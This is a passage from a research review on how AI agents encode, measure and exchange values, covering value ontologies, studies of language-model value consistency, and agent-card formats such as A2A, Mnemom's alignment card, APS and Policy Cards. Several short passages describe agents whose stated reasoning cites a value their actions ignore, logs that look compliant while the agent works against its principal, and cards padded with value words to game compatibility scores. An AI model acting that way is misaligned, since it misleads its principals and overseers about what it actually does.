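### The AI-Ethics Ontology and IEEE 7007

*An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) starts from official principles instead of theories of values. Its AI-Ethics Ontology, dated April 2026, has 19 classes, including "principle", "requirement" and "framework", and 192 individual entries. The entries come from Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles and the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A company that operates in both places could use the ontology to look up which principles appear in each framework and how each describes them.

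The value awareness ontology can record who holds a given meaning, whereas Pileggi merges some meanings. He declares fairness in the Australian framework equivalent to fairness in the European one, and does the same for accountability, which is a principle in one framework and a requirement in the other. This makes searching easier, but a program that relies on the equivalence may apply one framework's account of fairness to a system that has to meet the other's. Pileggi warns that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies. Linking the hospital's and the charity's files this way would hide their most important disagreement.

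The AI-Ethics Ontology also has no data properties, the relations that OWL uses to attach numbers to things. It therefore has no ready way to store a weight or a threshold, and an agent could use it to look up a principle but not to decide how far a schedule satisfies that principle. Pileggi calls the ontology a proof of concept and says nobody outside the project has validated it yet.

The IEEE 7007 standard is narrower and sets out an ontology for ethically driven robotics and automation. Pileggi counts ontologies for such standards as specific to one field, while he intends his own to accommodate any framework for trustworthy AI. Organisations are probably more likely to keep to the terms of a published standard than to those of one researcher's prototype. Agreed terms would help a robot maker and a hospital write a contract, but the two parties would still have to agree separately on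 how the robot should weigh one patient's safety against another's comfort.

### Coexistence without agreement

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their ontologies remain interoperable even though the theories in them conflict. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the theories fit into one vocabulary without contradiction. This is fairly easy to achieve, because a file that records who said what can hold incompatible opinions, and an ontology with few constraints gives a reasoner few ways to find a contradiction. Pileggi deliberately kept such constraints to a minimum to avoid misrepresenting the original frameworks.

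Coexistence is still useful because it can reveal where two agents disagree. Before the schedulers exchange weights, the hospital's program could look up which properties the charity attaches to fairness and find equal numbers for each district. It could then report that the two sets of weights refer to different things, and the staff could discuss the difference. Osman and d'Inverno's graph allows the same check, but only between agents that already use their model. A common ontology could extend it to agents built on Montes and Sierra's model or Serramia's.

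Recording a disagreement in the ontology does not resolve it. If the two programs have to fill ten appointments by Friday, they cannot decide whom to book from a query that returns two definitions of fairness. Similarly, one file could give the tax fine a fairness score of 1 from direct judgement and a contribution of 0.42 from simulation. An average of the two would be meaningless. Recording how each number was produced can prevent that mistake, but it gives no reason to prefer one number to the other.

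The objection is correct, but it counts against an ontology only if someone expects a vocabulary to handle negotiation or aggregation. A more practical worry is whether the vocabulary would help agents built by different teams. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left that question open in 2024 and planned to test interoperability in a simulated or deployed system.

Zuppiroli and colleagues show that an ontology can run inside working agents. They connected theirs to SEMAS, a platform that turns web data into an agent's beliefs, and the agent's beliefs and intentions back into web data. The questions their ontology has to answer are about beliefs, desires, intentions and plans, not values, so this work does not test whether agents can exchange values.

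In such a test, two teams could build schedulers separately, let the schedulers exchange statements about fairness through the ontology, and measure how well each scheduler predicts the other's choices. The test would have to include weeks in which most of the longest-waiting patients live in one district, because the two schedulers' rules give different schedules only in those weeks.

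## Whether language models read a value word the same way

An ontology relies on each agent's own code to score a value, but an agent built on a language model may have no such code. If the hospital and the charity both switched to such agents, they could type the same instruction, "divide the appointments fairly", and leave each model to interpret what "fairly" means in practice.

Language models might apply the same standard when they interpret a value word, since developers train them on broadly similar text. But two models could apply different standards, and a single model could change its standard with the wording, the language or the task.

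### The standard behind "fair"

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examines which standard models apply when judging a division of goods. In one prompt, four pirates share ten items, and the model plays a pirate who values them at $236 in total and receives a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to him. A division is proportional if everyone gets at least an equal share by their own valuation. This pirate's share meets that standard because a quarter of $236 is $59. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's items. If another pirate held a bust, a diamond and a radio, worth $101 to the first pirate, he would prefer those items to his own, so the division would not be envy-free.

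The team gave models the questions that 150 people had answered. Each model's answers matched those of the corresponding people 55% to 67% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models were more likely than people to accept envy-free divisions, and their acceptance fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard.

For three of the models, the team also analysed the reasoning the models wrote before answering. When a model could see every pirate's items and was asked whether its share was acceptable, it usually checked for an equal share or for envy. When asked whether to swap, it reasoned mainly about its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. Part of this shift is reasonable, because a question about swapping prompts self-interested reasoning. But the hospital might ask its agent whether a schedule is acceptable while the charity asks whether to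 exchange it for another, and the same model could apply a different standard to each question.

### Taxonomies built for models

To compare models, researchers first needed a list of values to ask about. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws its list from 44 psychology questionnaires covering 453 values. It pairs each statement with the value it measures and a label of 1 or −1, which shows whether agreeing with the statement supports or opposes that value. Its hierarchy consists of pairs that link a value to a narrower one, copied from the original questionnaires, so no single tree connects all 453. The count is generous because it includes personality traits such as extraversion.

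For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude, the assistant developed by their employer Anthropic, from one week in February 2025. They set aside those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. A Claude model then named the values that the assistant's replies stated or implied. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

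This produced 3,307 different labels. Software grouped them by similarity into 266 clusters, then grouped those into 26 broader clusters, and finally into five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The lower levels keep distinctions that a program would lose if it matched only a single word, such as "autonomy". "Patient autonomy" in healthcare has ethical limits, "team autonomy" at work is about performance, and "learner autonomy" is about a student's development.

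Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but several labels can fit one reply, and another reader might have chosen a different one. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be biased towards finding certain values in Claude's replies, and that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures.

The taxonomy of Claude's values has words at its lowest level, and ValueBench has questionnaire statements. Neither has anything like the property nodes in Osman and d'Inverno's graph, so a model given either one still has to work out what would satisfy a value.

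### Measuring and setting the strength of a value

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to measure how strongly a text supports a value. It uses four theories: Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory, a list of duties and a list of rights. All four share one vector space, in which texts that express related values are close together, whereas ValueNet keeps its theories in separate modules.

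To build this space, seven language models classify each text within a theory's hierarchy, one level at a time. A label is accepted if at least five models agree on it or it leads by two votes, and people decide the remaining cases. Training then places texts from the same branch close together, but keeps those that support a value apart from those that oppose it. A set of 274 general situations, such as helping others, serves as reference points that connect the theories. Theories can then be compared, but the comparison relies on learned similarity rather than a rule that anyone could inspect and dispute.

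Kim and colleagues first tried to measure the strength of a value by asking several models to rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The ratings varied so much that the researchers tried rankings instead.

| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest model's score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored as supporting the value and others as opposing it | 48% | 29% |
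| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |

These results are some of the most direct evidence that models read value words differently. Some of the reversals are probably harmless, because two models could score a text 1 and −1 when it hardly concerns the value, but an average gap of 7 points on a 20-point scale is much harder to dismiss.

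In the ranking method, a model compares two texts and picks the one that supports the value more. Kim and colleagues used many such choices to estimate scores for 10,000 texts per value, with the same formula that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used for experts' comparisons. To score a new reply, a judge model ranks it among five of these texts, three times. A reply that always ranks between a text scored 3 and a text scored 7 gets a score between 3 and 7. The team fits each value separately, so a 6 for benevolence and a 6 for security do not mean equal strength. The scores are a kind of grounding, but they do not show how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

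The team then tried to steer ten models on 32 values, using 500 prompts. Each model had to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. In another version, the team gave the model sample texts written from that point of view instead of a description. The team measured the effect of steering as the steered reply's score minus the score of the model's ordinary reply.

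Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a lot when told to endorse or reject a value. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. Conformity hardly changed in either direction, while hedonism and most of the rights rose when models were told to endorse them but did not fall much when models were told to reject them. Security was already so high in ordinary replies that steering could mostly only lower it.

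Steering several values at once was less predictable. The effects of similar values roughly added up, but opposed values interfered. When the instruction was to reject both conformity and hedonism, one could fall sharply while the other barely changed or rose slightly. With five values at strengths of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value at 2 largely determined the result. If that value was universalism and benevolence was at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral, and conformity could fall even with a positive target. An agent that received another agent's five strengths and treated them as weights in a sum would therefore often mispredict the other agent's replies.

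The judge may account for part of these results, because it was Gemma 3, which was also one of the ten models tested and among the most steerable. The database's scores do match people's opinions reasonably well, as 25 evaluators agreed with its ordering of pairs of texts 85.3% of the time. But a reply can move in the requested direction by exaggerating a stereotype, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that responding to a condition does not show that a model represents the intended perspective faithfully. When Kim and colleagues tested this, adding a value profile to the prompt modestly raised the accuracy of predicting demographic groups' survey answers, from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4.

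### What written principles leave open

Developers also write values into specifications, documents that guide a model's training by describing how it should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that these documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild* and had three models write user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. For example, one request was for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The team also produced versions in which the user clearly leans towards one value. After removing failed attempts, they had over 410,000 requests.

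Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed the twelve replies on it. The measure of disagreement is the larger of the two values' standard deviations. For example, if six replies score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement.

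In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to provoke conflict, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also do not show whether the models interpreted a value differently or gave it a different priority.

The team's check against OpenAI's published specification comes closer to testing whether models read a value word the same way. Three models judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the specification, and their majority vote decided the result.

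| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five replies pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The middle column is unsurprising, because replies that differ widely are more likely to include at least one failure. The last column is more informative, because five very different replies should include an acceptable one if the document allows any. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found cases where the document seemed to allow none. For some risky requests, helping would violate the safety rules, and refusing would violate the instruction to assume good intentions. Still, even in the hardest sample, at least one OpenAI model passed about 95% of the time.

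The three judges often disagreed too, although they read the same document and the same replies. Any two agreed on between 68% and 77% of replies, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Applying the same rule about factual accuracy, one judge passed the reply because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The rule needs to specify whether omissions can make a reply inaccurate, and a longer description of why accuracy matters would not settle that.

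### Stable averages, unstable decisions

Some studies find models quite consistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions and found that answers stayed relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations into four languages, and multiple-choice and open formats. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the more advanced ones cluster around a narrow set of values, with less variety than any national population. They also describe answers that vary widely between identical runs, but their example is an emoji-prediction task, which is weak evidence about values.

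*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking agreement. Ten American and Chinese models chose between actions in 3,000 situations taken from online requests for advice. Each action reflected one of Schwartz's ten values. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99. However, this correlation compares how often each model chose each value overall, so two models could each choose benevolence in 15% of cases without ever choosing it in the same case. The average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed greatly.

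The language of a prompt can change a model's answers, and the effect differs between models. In an audit of personal dilemmas, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude's answers became more collectivist when the prompt was in a country's own language, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also describes how the links between values and moral judgements vary with the language. More detailed instructions seem to reduce the differences between languages. In tests for *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy varied by 16 percentage points between languages when it had only definitions of the values, and by 11 when it had a scoring rubric.

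Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, draw a much stronger conclusion from unstable decisions. They argue that an agent can follow a set of values only if its decisions form a coherent policy, one that responds to the morally relevant facts and ignores mere phrasing. They set four conditions:

- Stability: rewording a situation does not change how often the agent takes an action.
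- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, that rate stays the same or moves in one direction.
- Decisiveness: the agent does not choose more or less at random in the same situation.
- Pareto viability: the agent takes an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits.

They tested nine models in three invented deployments, each with five wordings and five levels of stakes. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service wants a direct answer about data policies, but the agent has instructions to send a link. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results, so completely failing one condition gives a score of zero.

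| Model | Chemical leak | Upgrade | Data policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one deployment. Models with high scores did not always behave alike. On data policies, Claude and Kimi had almost the same score, but Claude nearly always gave the details, while Kimi usually followed the instruction to send a link.

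Three deployments are too few to support Libert and colleagues' suggestion that alignment cannot currently apply in a meaningful way to agents built on language models. The team chose dilemmas with two defensible options, where a slight change of emphasis is most likely to change the decision. Llama's perfect score on the chemical leak also shows that a model can be coherent in a particular job. The decisiveness condition is debatable too, since picking either option may be reasonable when the two are on a par, although an agent that always waits for a person in such cases would get full marks. The results do justify demanding that developers test an agent on many wordings of its own task before relying on a value word in its instructions.

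### From questionnaire to task

Ren and colleagues noticed in 2024 that a model could rate its agreement with a statement one way and give a user the opposite advice. They rewrote the statements as requests for advice, because users ask for advice far more often than they ask a model to rate itself. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) reports a similar gap for fairness, which models rated the most important value in the abstract but gave lower priority in concrete decisions.

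Huang, Qin and colleagues found that the models' answers to Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire correlated with their choices in the advice situations at only 0.32. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the gap between answers and choices is not unique to models. When four of the models had to pick the action that best reflected a named value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average, so the gap doesn't seem to come from failing to recognise the values. Accuracy fell when the models were told to answer as a person who holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average.

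Choosing from four written options is still easier than acting on a value throughout a task. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* tested web agents that had a value in their instructions. The actions in two runs overlapped by 0.17 on average when the runs had the same value, compared with 0.08 when the values differed. The value had an effect, but most of the steps differed even between runs with the same value. Some agents used the language of the value in their reasoning but then followed a generic cue, such as clicking on discounts after being told to act on universalism. Someone who read only the agent's explanation, without checking its clicks, would have concluded that it was following the value.

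## Declaring values in the messages agents exchange

When agents from two organisations interact, neither can usually observe what the other does on its own systems. Each has only the messages they exchange and what the other's developers publish about it. Several recent proposals would include each agent's values in that published information, so that two agents could compare values before working together.

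### What an agent card contains

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing tasks between agents built by different teams. Google released it in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the project froze version 1.0 in March 2026, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August and has support from more than 150 organisations.

The protocol's central file is the agent card, which an organisation publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. Another agent downloads the card, checks whether the listed skills suit its task, and picks a way to connect. For example, the clinic's scheduler could find a card that lists sending appointment reminders as a skill, then send that agent a task.

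The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that may come from different vendors and be opaque to one another. Ghumare explains that one agent does not get access to another's tools, memory, model or plans. This lets a company offer an agent without revealing how it works, but nobody outside the company can look up how the agent scores fairness.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the current version, lists 14 standard fields for a card.

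| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, description, version, provider, signatures, icon, documentation |
| Connection | Supported interfaces, security schemes, security requirements |
| Abilities | Capabilities, skills, default input formats, default output formats |

None of the 14 is for values. A developer could still write "books appointments fairly" in the description, or add "fair" to the keywords for a skill. A language model choosing between agents could read those words, but it would have to interpret them itself, and models differ in how they interpret value words.

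Extensions offer a more orderly way to add values. The "capabilities" field can hold a list of them, each with an identifier, a description, a setting for whether other agents have to support it, and a block of free-form data. Google's *A2A Extensions* gives the example of an extension that adds timestamps to messages, and invites anyone to define and publish their own. *Extensions in A2A* describes a kind that only adds structured information to the card, which is all a value declaration needs. An invented entry for the hospital's scheduler might look like this:

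```json
{
  "uri": "urn:example:clinic-values:1",
  "description": "Values used to divide appointments",
  "required": false,
  "params": {
    "fairness": {"definition": "longest-waiting-first", "weight": 0.8},
    "continuity": {"definition": "usual-therapist", "weight": 0.2}
  }
}
```

The charity's program could use this entry only if its developers knew the extension. The A2A Project asks anyone who writes an extension to publish a specification defining the structure and meaning of its data. The protocol therefore provides a place to declare values, but whoever writes the extension defines what they mean.

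*Extension Manifest Convention*, an independent developer's proposal, points out that A2A 1.0 sets no structure for that data. It suggests that each extension publish a file that any program can use to check an entry's structure. It treats checks of meaning as a separate step, because an entry can have the right structure and still make no sense; its example is a card that requires acceptance but gives no address for sending it. Two clinics that define fairness in opposite ways would still pass both checks, as long as each entry was complete and consistent.

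### The alignment card

Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* is an open-source project with its own format for declaring values. It includes an alignment card, a log of the agent's decisions, and a value coherence handshake, which compares two cards. The project's example card is for a shopping agent.

| Part of the card | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Principal (whoever the agent acts for) | A human who has delegated authority to it |
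| Declared values | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data |
| Conflicts with | Deceptive marketing, hidden fees |
| Permitted actions | Search, compare, recommend |
| When to ask a person | A purchase worth more than 100 |
| Forbidden actions | Sharing credentials, subscribing to services |
| Audit | Keep logs for 90 days and allow queries |

In the project's quick-start instructions, the developer types the value names into a command as a comma-separated list. The procedure has no step for asking stakeholders or choosing a definition. The card's spending limit is a condition that a program can test, so it would count as a property in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy. The three values in the example are only labels, with no definitions or weights.

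The list of conflicting values looks useful, but it depends on agents declaring their values honestly. A shop's agent that charges hidden fees is unlikely to declare them as a value, so the shopping agent's program would not detect the conflict. The list should work better for honest disagreements, such as when one agent declares speed as a value and another lists it as a conflict.

For the handshake, a program supplies both cards and a description of the task. The software returns whether the cards are compatible, a score, and details of how the values align. Mnemom's overview of the project gives no formula for the score and no cut-off for compatibility, so a developer who read only the overview could not tell what the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 means.

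If the cards conflict, the software reports the conflict and leaves the developer to decide how to handle it. A comment in the sample code suggests referring the conflict to the principals or negotiating a narrower task. If the cards are compatible, the sample code starts the task immediately.

Mnemom acknowledges that the handshake compares declared values and does not verify that agents hold them or will act on them. The project also warns that an agent can produce perfect logs while acting against its principal's interests, and that a log matching the card does not make the agent safe.

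One of the log check's tests compares the values recorded beside each decision with those on the card, so an agent that wrote "fairness" beside every decision would pass it. In Mnemom's sample log, the shopping agent picks option A, which scored 0.85, over option B, which scored 0.72 and was flagged as sponsored content. The recorded reason mentions principal benefit. But A already had the higher score, so the value made no difference unless the agent had lowered B's score for being sponsored.

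The tests on actions are more reliable, because the card lists what the agent may do. An action performed under a name not on that list should fail the test. A separate test estimates how similar the log is in meaning to the card, from 0 to 1, and issues a warning below 0.5. This could catch some empty uses of value words, but a single score cannot show which meaning of fairness an agent applied.

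In its instructions, Mnemom adds the alignment card to the A2A agent card as a new top-level field, "alignment", which the current A2A specification does not define. Moving the alignment data into an extension would fix this mismatch and should be a small change. Mnemom's sample agent card also has a single web address at the top level, although version 1.0 of A2A replaced that field with a list of interfaces. The project page for version 0.4.0 of the software, *Agent Alignment Protocol*, contains the same sample.

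### Matching the words on two cards

An invented example shows what comparing labels can miss. The hospital's scheduler declares fairness, privacy and speed, and the charity's scheduler declares fairness, confidentiality and speed. A program counts the labels that match exactly and divides by the number of distinct labels on the two cards. This is one simple rule, and Mnemom's software may use a different one.

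The cards share fairness and speed, and there are four distinct labels in all, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The program treats privacy and confidentiality as different values, although they are nearly the same. It also counts fairness as a match, although the hospital means waiting time by it and the charity means equal numbers for each district. Correcting either mistake alone changes the score, but correcting both leaves it at 0.5.

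| What the program compares | Labels in common | Distinct labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Fairness, speed | 4 | 0.50 |
| Words, with confidentiality counted as privacy | Fairness, privacy, speed | 3 | 1.00 |
| Exact words, with the two kinds of fairness kept apart | Speed | 5 | 0.20 |
| Both corrections | Privacy, speed | 4 | 0.50 |

The top and bottom rows have the same score, but the disputes behind them are different. By exact words, the schedulers seem to agree on fairness and differ on privacy, but with both corrections the reverse is true. An agent that received only the score of 0.5 could not tell these cases apart and might ask its staff to discuss the wrong value.

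A program could use a language model to find near-synonyms, and it would probably match privacy with confidentiality. If it compared only the words, it would miss cases where two agents mean different things by fairness, because the word is the same. Near-synonyms are also not always safe to merge. An agent that collects every patient's full medical history and never shares it keeps the history confidential, but it violates privacy if privacy means collecting as little as possible.

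The score also depends on the formula used. If the program divides by the number of values on the hospital's card instead of the number of distinct labels, the exact-word score rises from 0.5 to 2/3 (about 0.67), which would make the two schedulers compatible if the cut-off were 0.6. But this formula is easy to exploit. If the charity's developers declared 20 values, including the hospital's three, they would score 3/3 = 1. Dividing by the number of distinct labels would give 3/20 = 0.15, which penalises padding but also penalises organisations that give a fuller account of their values.

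*Show HN*, the launch post for Mnemom's protocol, reports that an agent that values "move fast" and one that values "rollback safety" get a low coherence score. This is sensible, since a team that rushes out changes may neglect ways of undoing them. But the two phrases share no words, so exact matching would also give them a low score without detecting any conflict. Pairs such as privacy and confidentiality would be a better test, as would agents that use the same word differently.

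### Required principles and rules for actions

Another proposal treats values as conditions attached to a task. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) describes a protocol for tracing who authorised an agent to do what. When one agent delegates a task to another, it passes on limits in seven dimensions, including how much the second agent may spend, when its authority expires and which principles it must follow. Each further delegation can tighten these limits but never loosen them.

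The principles make up a "values floor", a set of identifiers such as "privacy". The rule for passing it on is

V_parent ⊆ V_child

where V_parent is the set of principles required in the original delegation and V_child is the set in the next one. Suppose the hospital's scheduler delegates reminders to a messaging agent and requires fairness and privacy. If the messaging agent delegates translation to a third agent, it can require fairness, privacy and accuracy. It cannot require just privacy and accuracy, because that would drop fairness.

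Later delegations can add principles but not remove them. A program can easily enforce this rule, which prevents a subcontractor from quietly dropping a principle. But the draft does not rank the principles or define them. If the set contains both transparency and confidentiality, the messaging agent has no guidance on whether to tell a patient's daughter about an appointment. The chance of such conflicts can only grow as delegations add principles.

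Pidlisnyi's draft is much stricter about money. It treats amounts in different currencies or other units as incomparable, defines no conversion between them, and forbids an agent from changing the unit when it passes on a spending limit. Fairness has no similar protection. The hospital could require "fairness" in its own sense, and a charity further down the chain could instead apply equal numbers for each district while keeping the required identifier.

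The draft also separates four kinds of evidence for claims about an agent's identity. The receiving system may have observed the fact directly, the infrastructure that runs the agent may have attested to it, an outside provider may have confirmed it, or the agent may have declared it. An entry on an alignment card would normally be the last kind. Stronger evidence would help with values only if the outside provider stated what it had tested, so a certificate for "fairness" with no definition would not settle the clinic's dispute.

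Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file of rules that accompanies a deployed agent. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which can be to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The hospital might write:

- subject: appointment scheduler
- action: offer
- resource: this week's appointments
- condition: the patient is among the ten who have waited longest
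- effect: allow

A second rule could refer all other offers to a person. Together, these rules express what the hospital means by fairness without using the word. The charity's program could use them to determine how the hospital would divide the appointments, which it could not do from the label on an alignment card. But the rules don't include the hospital's reasons, so the program could not determine whether the hospital might accept another way of being fair.

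Policy Cards handle context well. Each card has to state the application, stakeholders and jurisdictions it covers, so a hospital could have one card for physiotherapy and another for surgery. A card can also contain temporary exceptions, each with an approver, a reason and a time limit. The rule format in the paper has no field for priority, but a card can set thresholds on measurements and trigger an audit or a referral when the agent breaches a critical one. The hospital could set a minimum share of appointments for the longest-waiting patients, but it could not record how much continuity is worth giving up for a shorter wait.

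Mavračić supplies software that checks the cards for missing sections and some inconsistencies, such as an expiry date earlier than the start date. In the printed schema, a condition can be any string of text. A condition with its inequality reversed would therefore pass the checks described in the paper. The hospital and the charity would also still need a common language for conditions before either program could run the other's rules. The schema rejects undefined sections, so a developer could not add one for values without changing the schema, but the references section could link to a separate taxonomy.

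| | Alignment card | Values floor | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Value labels and limits on actions | Identifiers of required principles | Rules with conditions |
| Who sets it | The agent's developer | Whoever delegates the task; later delegations can add to it | The organisation that deploys the agent |
| Can it rank values? | Not in the published example | No | No, but it can set thresholds |
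| Context | The handshake can take a task description | One delegation | Application, stakeholders and jurisdictions |
| Standing | A company's open-source project | An individual's Internet-Draft | A preprint by one author at a company |

Of the three, the Policy Card comes closest to a common grounding because it contains conditions. The values floor is the easiest to compare automatically. A project could combine the two by giving each required principle an identifier that points to a set of rules. "Fairness" in the hospital's delegation would then refer to the waiting-time rules, and an agent that applied equal numbers could no longer claim to meet the requirement.

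### Standing and adoption

None of these three proposals is an adopted standard. Pidlisnyi's draft has the format of an Internet standards document and uses words such as "MUST", but those requirements apply only to software that claims to conform to APS. The draft is an individual submission dated 4 July 2026 and expires on 5 January 2027. According to its status note, readers should cite such drafts only as work in progress. Mavračić calls Policy Cards a standard, but the paper is a proposal from his company. Mnemom's overview lists international standards and laws that the protocol is meant to support, but this list is not a certification from the bodies concerned.

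A2A itself has much broader backing, although public use seems to be small. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 agent cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Companies may use many more agents on private networks, which a public search cannot reach. The count includes agent cards of every kind, so it doesn't show that anyone declares values on them.

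There seems to be no published evidence that anyone has adopted value declarations, and no independent test of whether a compatibility score predicts how well two agents work together. Mnemom describes a live demonstration in which four agents handle a failure in a running system, Pidlisnyi has written software for APS in two programming languages, and Mavračić gives example cards for finance, healthcare and defence. All three come from the formats' designers and show that the formats can be implemented. To test the score, an independent team would have to give agents from different developers real tasks and count how often "compatible" pairs ended up in disputes over values and how often "incompatible" pairs worked together without trouble.

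### Thin formats and false assurance

There is a good case for a format with little more than labels. Developers could add one to existing agents without agreeing on a theory of values or on what fairness means in every hospital. Without any format, the two schedulers would exchange tasks anyway, and their staff might discover the disagreement only after patients had been booked. A published declaration also gives people something to quote if an organisation's agent acts against it. Richer descriptions, such as those in an ontology, require more work from both sides before either benefits.

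A program may mistake matching labels for agreement. In Mnemom's sample code, a "compatible" result is enough to start the task. The warnings about declared values are in the documentation, which the developer may read only once, but the agent acts on the result every time. False matches are likely to be common, because almost every organisation would list fairness and transparency. If agents choose partners by their declared values, developers will have a reason to add whichever words attract work.

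A digital signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. It may also be unclear who is responsible for those claims. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The two clinic organisations could settle that in a contract, but an agent that finds a stranger's card on the web has no contract to rely on.

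A minimal format seems worth having as long as agents use it to find questions that need answers, not to certify agreement. Each label should include an identifier for its definition, the organisation that wrote it and a date. A comparison could then report one of three results for each value: same definition, different definitions, or unknown. Two cards that contain only the word "fairness" would get "unknown", which the software should not count towards compatibility. Most early comparisons would come back unknown, making the handshake less impressive, but developers would be less likely to mistake the result for permission to proceed.

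Agents can also share information that isn't in their cards, because A2A messages can carry structured data. The hospital's program could send the charity's program several possible schedules for an invented week in which eight of the ten longest-waiting patients live in the north, and ask it to rank the schedules by fairness. The answer would reveal the disagreement over fairness without either program having to disclose how it works. A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for more input, so staff could discuss the difference before either program booked anyone.

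The hospital would learn more from a few test weeks than from a list of words, but it still wouldn't have proof. The other agent could answer one way and book patients another, and an agent built on a language model might give a different ranking if the hospital reworded the question. The hospital would have to keep comparing the answers with the schedules that the charity's program actually proposes.
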